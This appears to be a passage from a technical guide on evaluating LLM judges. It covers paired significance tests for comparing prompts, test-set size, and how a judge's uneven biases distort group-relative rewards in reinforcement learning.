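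With four wordings, four example draws and two orders, the full procedure takes 32 calls per pair, or 12,800 for 400 pairs. A small judge on the user's own machine can often handle that many. Giving each wording its own example draw reduces the total to 3,200, but then the user can't separate the effect of the wording from that of the examples.

### Comparing two prompts on the same cases

A paired test ignores the cases on which both prompts are right or both are wrong. Let b be the number of cases that only the new prompt gets right, and c the number that only the old prompt gets right. McNemar's test then uses

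z = (b − c) / √(b + c).

A study that compares two prompts on the same cases should publish its individual verdicts as well as its totals, because a paired test depends on how many verdicts changed in each direction. Suppose the old prompt is right on 300 of 400 cases and the new one on 316. A test that treats the two results as separate samples gives a z of about 1.3. If the new prompt corrects 36 wrong verdicts and spoils 20 right ones, the paired z is 16/√56, or 2.1, and the gain is unlikely to be chance. If it corrects 90 and spoils 74, the gain is the same size but the paired z is only 1.2.

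When the judge sees each pair in both orders, the two verdicts aren't independent, so the formula no longer applies directly. Bellibatlu and colleagues handle this by resampling whole items, with all their verdicts, 2,000 times and measuring how much the result varies.

Detecting a small difference between prompts requires a large test set. If one prompt is right and the other wrong on 10% of cases, a test needs about 2,000 cases to have an 80% chance of detecting a two-point difference in accuracy. In *JudgeSense*, 36 of 87 measured effects were smaller than the test could reliably detect. Those results are inconclusive and don't show that wording has no effect.

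### Testing a judge that supplies rewards

In reinforcement learning, a judge's overall leniency can matter less than its ability to rank responses to the same request. Many training methods reward a response for scoring above the average of its group, a set of responses to one request. Suppose the judge's score for response i is

score = qᵢ + c + eᵢ,

where qᵢ is the response's quality, c is an error shared by the whole group, and eᵢ is an error specific to that response. Subtracting the group's average score removes c but leaves the differences between the eᵢ.

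For example, suppose three responses have qualities of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. If the judge adds 0.1 to every score, their rewards relative to the average are still +0.2, 0 and −0.2. If the judge instead adds 0.3 to only the last response because that response is longer, the scores become 0.8, 0.6 and 0.7, and the relative rewards become +0.1, −0.1 and 0. Training would then favour the worst response over the second-best.

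When training compares responses within a group, a judge's leniency cancels out only if it raises every score by the same amount, which a yes-or-no judge can't do. Suppose four responses have Yes-minus-No logit differences of 1.5, 0.4, −0.4 and −2, so an unbiased judge accepts the first two. With a bias of 0.9 towards Yes, the judge also accepts the third, which then earns the same reward as the first two. With a bias of 2.5, the judge accepts all four, and the model being trained learns nothing from the group. If training uses a fixed pass mark instead, even leniency that raises every score equally matters.

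Testing a judge for training within groups requires several responses per request. In Landesberg's data, differences between requests accounted for 74% of the variance in GPT-5's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores. Training within groups ignores these differences, as best-of-n selection does. An overall correlation is therefore less informative than one calculated after subtracting each request's average from both the judge's scores and the reference scores. It also helps to report how often all the responses in a group get the same score. Landesberg studied selection and did not train a model, so applying this to training is an inference from how group-based training methods calculate rewards.

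The same reasoning suggests using the same wording and examples to judge every response in a group. If the prompt changes from one response to the next, score shifts that would have cancelled out become errors specific to each response. The wording can still vary between requests.

Training also changes the responses the judge scores, and makes those it overrates more common. A judge that passes the initial test should therefore be tested again on responses from the partly trained model, by comparing its scores with human labels or an objective check such as unit tests.
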